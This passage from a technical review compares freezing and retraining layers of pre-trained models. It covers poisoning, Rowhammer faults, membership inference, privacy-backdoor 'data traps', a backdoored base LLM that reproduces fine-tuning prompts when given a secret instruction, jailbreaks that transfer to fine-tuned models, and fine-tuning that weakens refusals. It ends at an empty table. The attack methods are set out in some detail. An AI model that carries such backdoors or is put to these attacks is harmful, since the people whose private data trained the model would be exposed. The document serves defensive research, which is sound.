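A labeller will call p a dog. Fitting that label during training shifts the head's boundary so that p's features fall on the dog side, which usually puts the fish photograph on that side too. The attacker never has to alter the fish photograph, so the attack works even when someone else controls the inputs to the finished system.

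In 1,099 trials with a frozen base, an attack using one poisoned image among about 1,800 training images succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack always worked partly because the dataset was small. The head had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible.

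An attack with a single poisoned image failed when all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were trained. Training changed the early layers until the poisoned image, a frog, had frog features again, while the target, an aeroplane, kept its aeroplane features. The final layer's decision boundary barely moved, whereas in the frozen model it had turned by 23 degrees on average.

Against full training, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. It succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane and the poisons were frogs, it succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% on the aeroplanes the model was least sure about. The frozen and fully trained experiments used different networks and data, so only the general contrast is reliable. When every layer is trained, this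 attacker evidently needs many more images and is less certain to succeed.

Matching features in this way works poorly if the attacker doesn't know the owner's base. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) presents a version that surrounds the target with several poisoned images instead of matching it with one. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, a linear head's scores for the target are the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. So if the head puts every poison in the attacker's class, it must put the target there too. The weighted-average condition is easier to meet than an exact match, so it is more likely to hold in a network the attacker hasn't seen.

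### Memory faults in shared layers

Frozen layers also match the public base byte for byte in the computer's memory. Some cloud machines save space by keeping one physical copy of any memory page that several customers have in common. If an attacker on the same machine loads the same base, the attacker and the owner can end up sharing one physical copy of the frozen layers.

Normally, the system separates the copies as soon as someone writes to one of them. Rowhammer, a hardware fault, gets around this because intensive access to some rows of memory can flip bits in a neighbouring row without the system registering a write. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied how one such flip affects a neural network. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.15625 into about 5 × 10³⁷, which dominates everything else the network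 computes. In most of the 19 networks they examined, 40% to 50% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip would cut accuracy by more than a tenth.

Someone who has the public base model can find the vulnerable weights in advance. In tests on traffic signs and flowers, every vulnerable weight in the base model's frozen layers was also vulnerable in the downstream model, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. Hong and colleagues simulated the hardware attack, using recorded faults from 12 memory set-ups, and estimated that finding a usable fault would take seconds to minutes.

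Retraining should close this route, because even tiny changes to the weights make the memory pages differ, so the system no longer merges them. LoRA would leave it open if the owner keeps the adapter separate, since the base weights stay identical to the public file. A cloud provider can protect every customer by not merging memory between them. Storing weights as 8-bit integers also limits how much one bit flip can change a weight, and it eliminated the vulnerable weights in a small digit classifier.

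### Moving the features away from the public ones

Wang and colleagues tried two main defences against their feature-matching attack. In the first, the owner deletes random pixels from an image, classifies it, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. With about 40% of pixels deleted, the attack's targeted success rate on faces fell from 92.6% to 30.3%, and clean accuracy fell to 91.4%. On irises, deleting 2% of pixels reduced accuracy to 51.9%.

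Their second defence addresses the cause. The owner unfreezes every layer and trains the downstream model to classify well, with the condition that

Σ ‖T_K(x) − S_K(x)‖ > D

where S_K gives the downstream model's features at layer K, D is a minimum distance, and the sum runs over the training images. (The full formula gives more weight to neurons that matter more to the next layer.) The attacker can still match T_K, but the private model now uses S_K.

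On faces, this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.9% and clean accuracy from 98.55% to 95.69%. On irises, the success rate fell to 12.6%, and accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.0%. Training the face model took two hours instead of a few minutes. The researchers' own test for identifying the base model also failed on the new features.

Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91% of the time on faces and 95% on irises. This defence greatly helps an owner who mainly fears impersonation, but does little for one who needs every traffic sign read correctly.

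Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, aimed to stop untargeted attacks too. In their defense, the model's owner builds small checking models that each distinguish only two classes. The owner prunes each checker heavily, removing connections that its two classes don't use, which makes its features differ from the base model's. The main model classifies an image first, then five randomly chosen checkers that cover the predicted class classify it again. If any of them predicts a different class, the system rejects the image.

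This defence rejected over 90% of adversarial inputs, while Wu and colleagues found that the two earlier defences stopped only about 20% of untargeted attacks on faces and 40% on traffic signs. It reduced clean accuracy by up to 10%, which is a lot for a login system. It also needs a checker for every pair of classes, which means 3,403 models for their 83 faces, although the system runs only five of them on each image.

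### Starting from random weights

Full fine-tuning starts from the public weights and may not change them much. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, measured how much this helps an attacker, using a version of Rezaei and Liu's attack that limits the change to each pixel. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on five photo datasets. The table shows how often the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

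| Collection | Head only | Full fine-tuning | From scratch | Renofeation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 96.1% | 89.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Birds | 96.5% | 50.3% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Human actions | 92.5% | 73.8% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Indoor scenes | 89.0% | 54.8% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flowers | 86.4% | 14.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Unlike the 2018 results, these compare training methods on the same task and network. Full fine-tuning always helped, by between 7 and 72 percentage points. The attack was less successful when the trained model's weights and features were further from the base's. The dog task benefited least, probably because its photographs came from ImageNet, which the base was trained on, so the inherited features needed little change. The limit on pixel changes was loose (0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the high attack success rates don't show that barely visible changes would work as well.

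Training from scratch made the attack nearly useless, but it also reduced clean accuracy on human actions to 51.9%, against 77.2% with full fine-tuning. Renofeation, the method that gives the paper its name, tries to avoid this loss. The model starts from random weights θ and learns the new task while imitating the features of the base, whose weights are θ₀. It minimises

L_task + λ Σ_l ‖f_l(x, θ) − f_l(x, θ₀)‖²

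where f_l gives the features at layer l and λ sets the importance of imitation. The owner has few training images, so the two networks agree on those images but can respond quite differently to the unusual inputs that an attacker creates.

With imitation from a random start alone, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time on human actions. Chin and colleagues therefore made the imitation less exact by randomly dropping features during training and averaging the weights from different points in the run. This produced the low attack success rates in the table. Clean accuracy on four collections was either higher than with full fine-tuning or within about a tenth of a point of it, but it was 3.7 points lower on dogs.

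With a third of the bird photographs, about ten per species, the method still reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 26.1% for a model trained from scratch. The method is a defence against people who know the base model, but these tests don't cover attackers who probe the finished model directly.

### Vision-language and language models

Full fine-tuning gave at least some protection to the image classifiers that Chin and colleagues trained. The evidence is mixed for models that produce text, and an owner shouldn't count on fine-tuning to protect them.

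Most of this work concerns *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) targets vision-language models, which take both images and text. The attacker slightly alters the image-processing part of the public base model in many ways to imitate the effects of fine-tuning, and looks for an input that works despite the changes. The attack succeeded over 86% of the time on fine-tuned versions of the base model, including some fine-tuned specifically for safety.

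Such attacks depend on the two models sharing features. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text jailbreaks could transfer between the vision-language models in one collection, although image jailbreaks had failed to. A text attack computed on two of these models had success rates from 0 to 100% on the others, with some sign that it did better on models built from the same language model.

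Attacks developed for image classifiers don't carry over directly to language models. *One Leak Away* (2025) argues that access to a base model increases the jailbreak risk for its fine-tuned versions. It also reports that early layers change more under fine-tuning in large language models than in vision models, which makes attacks that perturb those layers less effective. Adding noise to imitate fine-tuning worked on vision-language models but performed poorly on large language models.

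In *Snare* (2026), strings of text that jailbroke several base models never worked on versions with LoRA adapters designed to defend against such strings. This is little evidence that an adapter trained only to summarise contracts or answer customers would offer the same protection.

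## Whose private data leaks under each choice

The choice between freezing and retraining affects the privacy of two groups: the people whose records trained the base model, often without their knowledge, and the people whose records the new owner trains on, who might be its patients or customers. Retraining tends to degrade the information the model stores about the first group, but it also lets more weights store information about the second. A publisher who has tampered with the base model can make the second group's data leak much more.

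### The people whose records trained the base

Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, and most membership inference relies on this. The attacker checks how confident the model is in a record's correct label. After transfer learning that label may no longer exist, because the owner has replaced the head.

Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, got around this by using all the downstream model's outputs together. In one of their examples, the base model's training data included a photograph of a dugong, but the new task had no dugong class. Given that photograph, models built on this base were more confident in "elephant" and "platypus" than models whose base hadn't been trained on it. Confidence in "scissors" was nearly the same for both.

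To use such traces, the attacker trains 128 imitation models, about half of them on data that include the target record, and fine-tunes each one for the new task. The attacker then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on that record, sends the record to the real downstream model, and gives that model's outputs to the classifier. The attacker only needs to query the real model, but must know its design, how its owner trained it, and roughly what the pre-training and fine-tuning data look like. The model must also return a probability for every class.

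The table gives the attack's true-positive rate on the base's training images at two fixed false-positive rates. The percentages in brackets are the share of all weights that the owner trained.

| New task and layers trained | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101, head only | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| Caltech 101, last two blocks (34%) | 11.0% | 26.5% |
| Caltech 101, last three blocks (96%) | 7.7% | 20.6% |
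| CIFAR-10, head only | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, last two blocks (62%) | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, last three blocks (90%) | 1.1% | 4.7% |

(One of the paper's own tables labels the second and third rows as CIFAR-10 results, but the text makes clear that they belong to Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.)

Abascal and colleagues describe the effect of retraining as a slight decrease. That understates the result on Caltech 101, where the attack's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell by nearly two thirds. The reliability of the attacker's individual guesses fell less. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 images that were in the base model's training data and 10,000 that weren't. With a frozen base, the attack flags 207 of the first group and about 10 of the second, so 95% of the flagged images were in the training data. After the owner retrains three blocks,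 the attack flags 77 of the first group and about 10 of the second, so the share is still 89%.

### Why related tasks leak more

Abascal and colleagues also analyse a much simpler case, in which someone publishes an average instead of a neural network. Let x̄ be the mean of n old records and ȳ the mean of some new ones, where each record is a list of d numbers. The published estimate is

μ̂ = α x̄ + (1 − α) ȳ

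where α is the weight given to the old data. The attacker measures how closely the random error in μ̂ lines up with the peculiarities of one person's record. For someone outside the old data this measure averages zero, and for someone in it the average is αd/n. The leak therefore shrinks as α does.

The publisher would choose α to estimate the new data's mean as accurately as possible, which means relying less on old data that differ from the new. In one example with d = 12,000, the best α was about 0.77, and the attack had an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When the distance between the old and new means doubled, the best α fell to 0.51 and the AUC to 0.78.

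The image models showed a similar pattern. With a frozen base trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack found 5.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate when the new task was a coarser labelling of CIFAR-100, and 2.0% when it was CIFAR-10. For pet breeds, which the base had not learned to recognise, the owner had to train every layer to get a useful model. The AUC was then just 0.55, and the attack found 2.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The task and the number of trained layers both changed in that test, so it can't show which mattered more.

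In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had earlier found almost no leak of this kind. Their attack had an AUC of 0.906 on a base model, but between 0.495 and 0.528 on three fully fine-tuned versions. They concluded that the downstream model would not leak membership in the base's training data. That conclusion is too strong, because they used a single imitation model and a general classifier, whereas Abascal and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each record. On the pet task, a simpler attack that Abascal and colleagues tried for comparison also did no better than guessing, but their main attack found a faint signal.

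The leak also occurs with text. Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned the last third of Transformer-XL, a public language model with 283 million parameters, to sort text by topic. At a 1% false positive rate, their attack identified 8.8% of the passages from the model's original training data when the fine-tuning texts resembled that data, and 4.2% when they came from a question-and-answer site. These figures are weak evidence of how much a large model would leak, because Transformer-XL is tiny by current standards and the researchers lacked the resources to train imitation models from scratch.

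All of this matters mainly when the base itself is private, for example when a company fine-tunes its own unpublished model for customers who can only send queries. If the base is public, an attacker can query it directly, and no choice by a downstream owner can protect the people whose data trained it. A direct attack on the base behind the Caltech 101 models found 37.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

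### Why a private head doesn't protect them

Owners of sensitive data sometimes train with differential privacy, which puts an exact limit on any one record's influence. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

where M is the training procedure, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. It makes training slower and less accurate, so owners often freeze the base and train only the head this way.

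In this definition, D is the *new* dataset, so the guarantee compares two heads trained on different versions of D, both using the same frozen layers φ. For someone whose record trained the base, the comparison that matters is between φ and the φ′ that the publisher would have obtained without that record. Nobody added noise to φ, and the finished model computes h(φ(x)), so its outputs can still reveal a difference between φ and φ′, however much noise went into the head h.

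Abascal and colleagues trained the head with differential privacy at a strict setting, ε = 0.5. On CIFAR-100 with its coarser labels, the attack's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 5.7% to 3.3%. They attribute the fall to the head's lower accuracy on its task. To protect the people whose records are in the base's training data, the publisher has to train the base with differential privacy or leave those records out.

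Some people may be in both datasets if the base was trained on much of the public web. Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that limit is about 0.16%. For roughly 1,000 images that were in both datasets, the attack reached a true-positive rate of 2.5%, more than 15 times the limit. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only what the head's training reveals. But an owner who promised those people ε = 0.5 would be giving them a false assurance.

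### The people in the new training data

Frozen weights can't hold anything about the owner's records, so an owner who freezes more layers should leak less. Zou and colleagues found this pattern. They fully fine-tuned a small image network on three collections of photographs, and their attack identified the new training images with an AUC of 0.954 to 0.998. The attack became steadily less successful as they froze the network's five blocks one after another, starting from the input.

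In their last step, they froze all five blocks, which by their own account left nothing to train. This step shows only that an unchanged model contains no information about new data. It doesn't test a head trained on a frozen base.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested that on language models in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022) and apparently found the opposite. Training only the head exposed the new data more than full fine-tuning did, while small adapters seemed less vulnerable.

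Part of the explanation may be that a language model's head can be far larger than an image classifier's. An image classifier with 500 features and 100 classes has 50,000 weights in its head. A language model's head scores every entry in its vocabulary. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the head has 50,257 × 768 weights, or about 38.6 million, which gives it plenty of capacity to memorise text.

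Size can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning trains the same head along with all the other layers. When the features are fixed, only the head can adjust to fit the data. It may reduce the training loss by memorising particular word sequences, where a fully trained model could have improved its features instead.

Attackers also have an advantage if they can compare the finished model with its base. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the public base and the fine-tuned model's weights, as anyone does when an owner publishes a LoRA adapter. For each text, the attacker subtracts the fine-tuned model's loss from the base's. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the loss on a common phrase from 1.2 to 1.1 and the loss on an unusual medical case from 3.0 to 2.0. An attacker with only the final losses would pick the common phrase as the likelier training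 example, but the larger drop points to the medical case. A frozen public base therefore shows the attacker exactly how the model behaved before it was trained on the owner's data.

Ran and colleagues tested 15 membership inference attacks on three language models after three passes through the new data. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for chatbot conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions. Attacks that did not compare the model with its base reached at most 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689. An earlier group had reported that LoRA resisted membership inference, but Ran and colleagues point out that the group had tried only one attack.

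When Ran and colleagues left the adapters out of the up and gate matrices in each block, the AUC on news fell from 0.765 to 0.620. They enlarged the remaining adapters to keep the number of trained weights about the same, so the drop came from the position of the trained weights. On the medical questions the AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.654, but the model also became somewhat worse at the task.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

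*LoRA-Leak* shows that LoRA models leak, but it does not show whether they leak more than fully fine-tuned ones. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) compares the two directly on four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. It uses simulated customer-service conversations and artificial biographies, both containing invented names, phone numbers and order numbers.

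Das and colleagues measure privacy only on sensitive details such as tracking numbers. A model that predicts a tracking number correctly has almost certainly memorised a conversation, whereas it can probably predict "Have a nice day" without having done so. They had GPT-4 mark the sensitive words in the training data, then recorded the fine-tuned model's loss on those words. A low loss means that the model can reproduce them.

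Full fine-tuning memorised the sensitive details quickly, while LoRA did so much more slowly. For most of the training, LoRA protected them about as well as DP-SGD, with roughly half the computation. The advantage shrank with long training and on the larger models. Das and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they planted a made-up identity number in the data ten times and measured how readily each model produced it.

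LoRA doesn't guarantee privacy, though it may offer some protection because it confines each update to a small set of directions, which can remove part of any one record's influence. The proof offered for this protection shows that restricting a gradient to fewer directions can never make it longer. But if a record's gradient already lies in the directions that LoRA allows, the restriction removes nothing, and there is no equivalent of differential privacy's ε to bound the worst case.

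The length of training may matter as much as the choice of layers. Ran and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, and their best AUC approached 1 on some models, even with LoRA. An owner who trains a small adapter for too long could easily leak more than one who fully fine-tunes and stops early. The best stopping point for privacy is often close to the best one for quality, because in these tests the loss on new text began to rise while the leak was still growing.

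Ran and colleagues also tested *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the AUC by as much as 0.154 and left the model's quality fairly stable. With DP-SGD, every attack did about as well as guessing, but training took 7 to 31 times as long and the models were noticeably worse.

### How a weight can store a photograph

The tests so far used a base model trained by an honest publisher. A hostile publisher can build data traps into the model, and *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how they work.

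Each trap is a single neuron that computes h = max(0, w · x + b), where x is the input, w a list of weights and b a constant. The attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs make h positive. When some training example x̂ does, the gradients are

∂L/∂w = g · x̂ and ∂L/∂b = g

where g = ∂L/∂h. One training step therefore subtracts ηg · x̂ from w and ηg from b. Anyone who knows the original values can divide the first change by the second and recover x̂ exactly.

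For example, let x̂ be a two-pixel image with brightness values 0.2 and 0.9, and let ηg = 5. The step reduces the two weights by 1.0 and 4.5, and b by 5. Dividing the weight changes by the change in b recovers the brightness values, 0.2 and 0.9.

The thousands of training steps that follow would normally blend this image with others, but the trap prevents this by shutting itself off. The step that stores the image also lowers the trap's sum w · x + b for any other image x by ηg(x̂ · x + 1). Brightness values are never negative, so in the example the sum drops by at least 5. If this keeps the sum below zero for every image, h and its gradients stay at zero, and later updates don't change the stored image.

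This works only if g is large and positive. Feng and Tramèr arrange for an active trap to overwhelm the rest of the model, so that it picks a class more or less at random. If the class is wrong, g is positive and the trap closes. If it happens to be right, g is negative and the trap stays open, and later images spoil its contents. With C classes the chance of success is 1 − 1/C, so k well-calibrated traps capture k(1 − 1/C) images on average. (One sentence in the paper calls 1 − 1/C the chance of failure, but the derivation shows that it is the chance of success.)

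Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small network and fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The expected number of captures is 64 × (1 − 1/10) = 57.6. In practice, some traps also fail because two images in the same batch set them off, which leaves a mixture of both. Most of the recovered images in the paper are almost indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also built traps into two widely used transformers, one for images and one for text, and recovered dozens of complete training examples.

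The attacker needs the weights of the finished model to read the traps directly, and an owner might publish those weights. Attackers who could only send queries recovered whole inputs from simple models. They could also tell with 100% accuracy whether a targeted record had been in the training data.

### Loose privacy guarantees against a hostile base

DP-SGD's guarantee for the owner's records holds whatever weights the owner starts from, including hostile ones. But many owners choose a large ε, which weakens the guarantee. Feng and Tramèr cite a deployment with ε above 9. The analysis behind the guarantee assumes a worst case, in which some weight changes only if one particular record is present and the attacker can watch every training step. Real attackers usually see only the final model, so owners have assumed that the true leak is far below the limit set by ε.

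A data trap is a weight that changes only when the targeted record appears and keeps that change until training ends, which is almost exactly the worst case that differential privacy's guarantee assumes. Feng and Tramèr found that a trapped model leaked nearly as much as the theoretical limit allows. At ε = 9 that limit is very weak. Since e⁹ is about 8,100, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.01% could have a true-positive rate of up to 81%. An owner who doesn't trust the base model therefore has to choose ε on the assumption that the model will leak as much as the limit allows.

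### Freezing the trap, and what PEFT leaves open

Freezing a layer disables this attack for any trap in that layer, because the trap's weights w and bias b never change. The neuron may still respond to x̂, but it stores nothing, so an attacker who compares its weights before and after training finds no difference. Feng and Tramèr tested only full fine-tuning and left LoRA for later work.

Under PEFT the adapters still learn from the owner's data, and a hostile base can influence what they learn and how the model reveals it. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an attacker who publishes the base and later sends ordinary queries to the finished model. Before publishing the base, the attacker trains it to repeat prompts from its training data when given a secret instruction. When the owner fine-tunes the model on new prompts,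 it memorises those too, and the same instruction retrieves them.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each. In the most successful realistic test, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the owner's prompts word for word. The share rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every prompt and made a very large number of queries. The tampered models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, and longer fine-tuning made the prompts easier to extract.

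Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made little difference to how much data leaked. Zhang and colleagues scored each output by how much of a real prompt it reproduced before going wrong, where 100% is an exact copy. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 30.6% with LoRA and 29.8% with full fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 40.0% with LoRA and 43.3% with full fine-tuning.

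Changing the loss worked much better than changing which weights were trainable. By default, several popular training programs teach the model to predict the user's prompt as well as the answer. When Zhang and colleagues left the prompts out of the loss, the average score on the Qwen model fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. They conclude that none of the defences they examined was satisfactory, but this one takes no extra effort to apply, and many owners don't need the model to predict prompts. It wouldn't protect secrets in the answers, which the model has to learn. Differential privacy also stopped the theft, but it cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.

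An owner could also look for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training prompts. The tampered model scored noticeably higher than a clean one when the attacker's instruction was ordinary English, but looked like a clean one when the instruction was a string of nonsense words. Replacing suspicious model code blocks malicious training instructions from stealing secrets, but it wouldn't help here because the backdoor is in the weights.

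A publisher with a more modest aim can tamper with a base model to strengthen membership inference. For instance, the base might start with an abnormally high loss on one person's record, so that a sharp fall after fine-tuning would reveal that the owner had trained on it. Wen et al. and Liu et al. published attacks of this general type in 2024. Feng and Tramèr consider them less damaging than data traps but easier to carry out, since the attacker only needs to query the finished model. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that research on these attacks covers PEFT as well as full fine-tuning.

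Sami and colleagues' attack applies to *federated learning*, in which many users train a shared model. Each user downloads the model, computes gradients on private records and sends only the gradients to a central server. With LoRA, those gradients cover just the adapters. In this attack, a hostile server supplies the frozen base, sets the adapters' weights before each round and sees the gradients each user sends back.

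An adapter's gradient can reveal its input for much the same reason as a data trap's. The gradient of the thin matrix that receives a layer's input is a weighted sum of the inputs, one for each word or word fragment in the text. Normally the inputs blend together, but Sami and colleagues designed the frozen layers to carry each word through unchanged and to make one chosen word dominate each part of the gradient, so the server can read the words one at a time.

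With rank-4 adapters, the server could reconstruct texts of 16 word fragments from a single gradient, almost perfectly on three of four models and fairly accurately on the fourth. When users combined 8 texts in each gradient, the server recovered at least 97.8% of the fragments, and with 64 texts it recovered 42% to 52%. A smaller adapter did not protect users' texts, because the server could collect different words from different layers. At rank 2, several layers together revealed as much as one layer at rank 16.

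This attack is possible because the base's frozen layers pass the user's words to the adapters intact. The attack also makes the model useless for its supposed task, because Sami and colleagues did not try to preserve accuracy. A user who watched the training loss might notice the problem, but the server needs only one round, and federated training often runs in the background overnight.

An owner who trains an adapter alone on a private machine sends no gradients to anyone, so this attack doesn't apply. The attack by Zhang and colleagues still applies, because it only requires querying the finished model.

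## What retraining costs when data are scarce

Retraining can weaken a backdoor and move a model away from its public weights, but it can also damage a sound base. Yao and colleagues' face model, for example, lost accuracy as they trained more of its layers on about 6,000 photographs. Retraining can also remove any resistance the base has to adversarial examples and, in a language model, any tendency to refuse harmful requests.

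### More weights than the data can determine

Suppose an owner has 500 labelled texts in ten classes and a pre-trained model the size of BERT, which turns each text into 768 features. A linear head has 7,690 parameters (768 × 10 weights plus 10 constants), or about 15 per text. Full fine-tuning can change about 110 million, or 220,000 per text. Many settings of those weights fit the 500 texts perfectly, but some rely on accidents of the sample, which causes overfitting.

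The number of trainable weights overstates the risk of overfitting in full fine-tuning, because training starts from useful weights and often ends near them. Freezing the base and training only the head reduces overfitting, but the risk is still higher than the head's small number of weights suggests. A linear head with 768 features can usually separate up to 769 examples into two groups whatever their labels, so it could fit 500 texts with random labels.

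Training more weights often brings no benefit. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, put a new head on a frozen ImageNet model and trained the head on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. The head had about 205,000 weights and correctly classified 88.84% of the training images and 68.88% of new ones. Adding one layer of 2,048 neurons to the head raised training accuracy to 100% but did not improve accuracy on new images. Adding more layers sometimes lowered accuracy on new images slightly.

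### Feature distortion and training the head first

Full fine-tuning can also make a model worse on inputs unlike its training data, even when the model does well on familiar ones. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a two-layer linear model.

In a small example, the base computes one feature, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head outputs v · z. Let b₁ = b₂ = 1 and the correct answer be 2x₁ + 2x₂. The feature is already correct, so the head only has to learn v = 2. The new head starts at v = 0, and the owner's training data contain only one kind of example, x = (1, 0) with the answer 2.

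- If the owner trains only the head, v rises to 2 and the model is right for every input.
- If the owner trains everything, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2. With small steps they stop at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero, so b₂ stays at 1. The model now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2.
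- If the owner trains the head first and then everything, v is already 2 when the base becomes trainable. The loss is zero, so nothing else changes.

Kumar and colleagues call the damage in the middle case *feature distortion*. Training changes the features only in the directions that the data cover, and the head then fits only the changed features.

Experiments tested this on real networks with six training sets and ten shifted test sets, which differed systematically from the training data. The pre-trained model was a ResNet-50 for five of the training sets and a CLIP model for the sixth, ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy and the results for DomainNet, where the owner trains on about 20,000 sketches of objects and the shifted test uses photographs, clip art and paintings.

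| Layers trained | Familiar data, average | Shifted data, average | DomainNet, familiar | DomainNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% | 84.5% | 55.5% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 89.4% | 79.7% |
| Head first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% | 91.6% | 80.7% |

DomainNet had a fairly small training set, and it was the only dataset on which head-only training beat full retraining on familiar data as well as on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its size may be the reason. The other training sets ran to more than a million examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the gap on shifted inputs. Variety matters more there, because a million photographs from one source can still leave many directions in feature space uncovered.

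Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the shifted test data itself, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and head-only training 67.1%. Full fine-tuning was more accurate when the new data closely resembled the training data, with 92.3% against 82.7% on a near-copy of CIFAR-10. It was also more accurate with a weaker version of the base model, with 71% against 66% on shifted animal photographs.

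Training the head first works because it leaves the features nearly unchanged. On the animal photographs, the features changed about one seventeenth as much as in ordinary full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues did not study backdoors, but a backdoor in features that barely change will presumably survive. An owner who trains the head first to protect accuracy should therefore not count on the later full fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

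### Keeping resistance to adversarial examples

A publisher can make a model resistant to adversarial examples by *adversarial training*, which alters images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. This often takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training and works poorly on small datasets, so an owner with little data has good reason to start from a model that is already resistant.

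Shafahi and colleagues started from a CIFAR-100 model with adversarial training. It classified 59.87% of ordinary images correctly, and 22.76% after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. A CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training scored 78.84% and 0.00%. When the researchers reset the last few blocks of an attack-resistant network and retrained them on ordinary images, the network stayed resistant. Its resistance dropped suddenly as they retrained earlier blocks too. They concluded that the resistance lies mainly in the features, which a frozen base keeps.

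Shafahi and colleagues then adapted the model to CIFAR-10 using only ordinary images. They either trained a new head or trained every layer with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the base's features. The penalty resembles Renofeation's, but they started from the base's weights instead of random ones to keep the base's strengths. In the second method, they trained only the head for the first half of training and every layer after that.

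| Base and training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base, head only | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| Resistant base, head only | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Resistant base, all layers, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Resistant base, all layers, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Resistant base, all layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Resistant base, all layers, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |

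Retraining with almost no penalty produced the most accurate model but destroyed nearly all the resistance. At λ = 0.005, the model was about as resistant as the frozen one and seven points more accurate on ordinary images. The gain was smaller when the researchers transferred between two halves of CIFAR-100, where retraining with a penalty that preserved the resistance raised accuracy from 58.48% to 63.32%.

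Even the best of these models misclassified more than four fifths of the attacked images. With plenty of data, adversarial training on the new task protects much better. Under a slightly weaker attack, a CIFAR-10 model trained that way from scratch was 53.11% accurate, compared with 22.66% for a new head on a frozen, resistant ImageNet base. But when Shafahi and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 to a few images per class, the model with the frozen base was more accurate on both ordinary and attacked images. It also outperformed a model that started from the same base and was then adversarially trained on the new task, which took three times as long.

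### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Publishers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model still refuses after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one pass through each dataset. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score, before and after fine-tuning.

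| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
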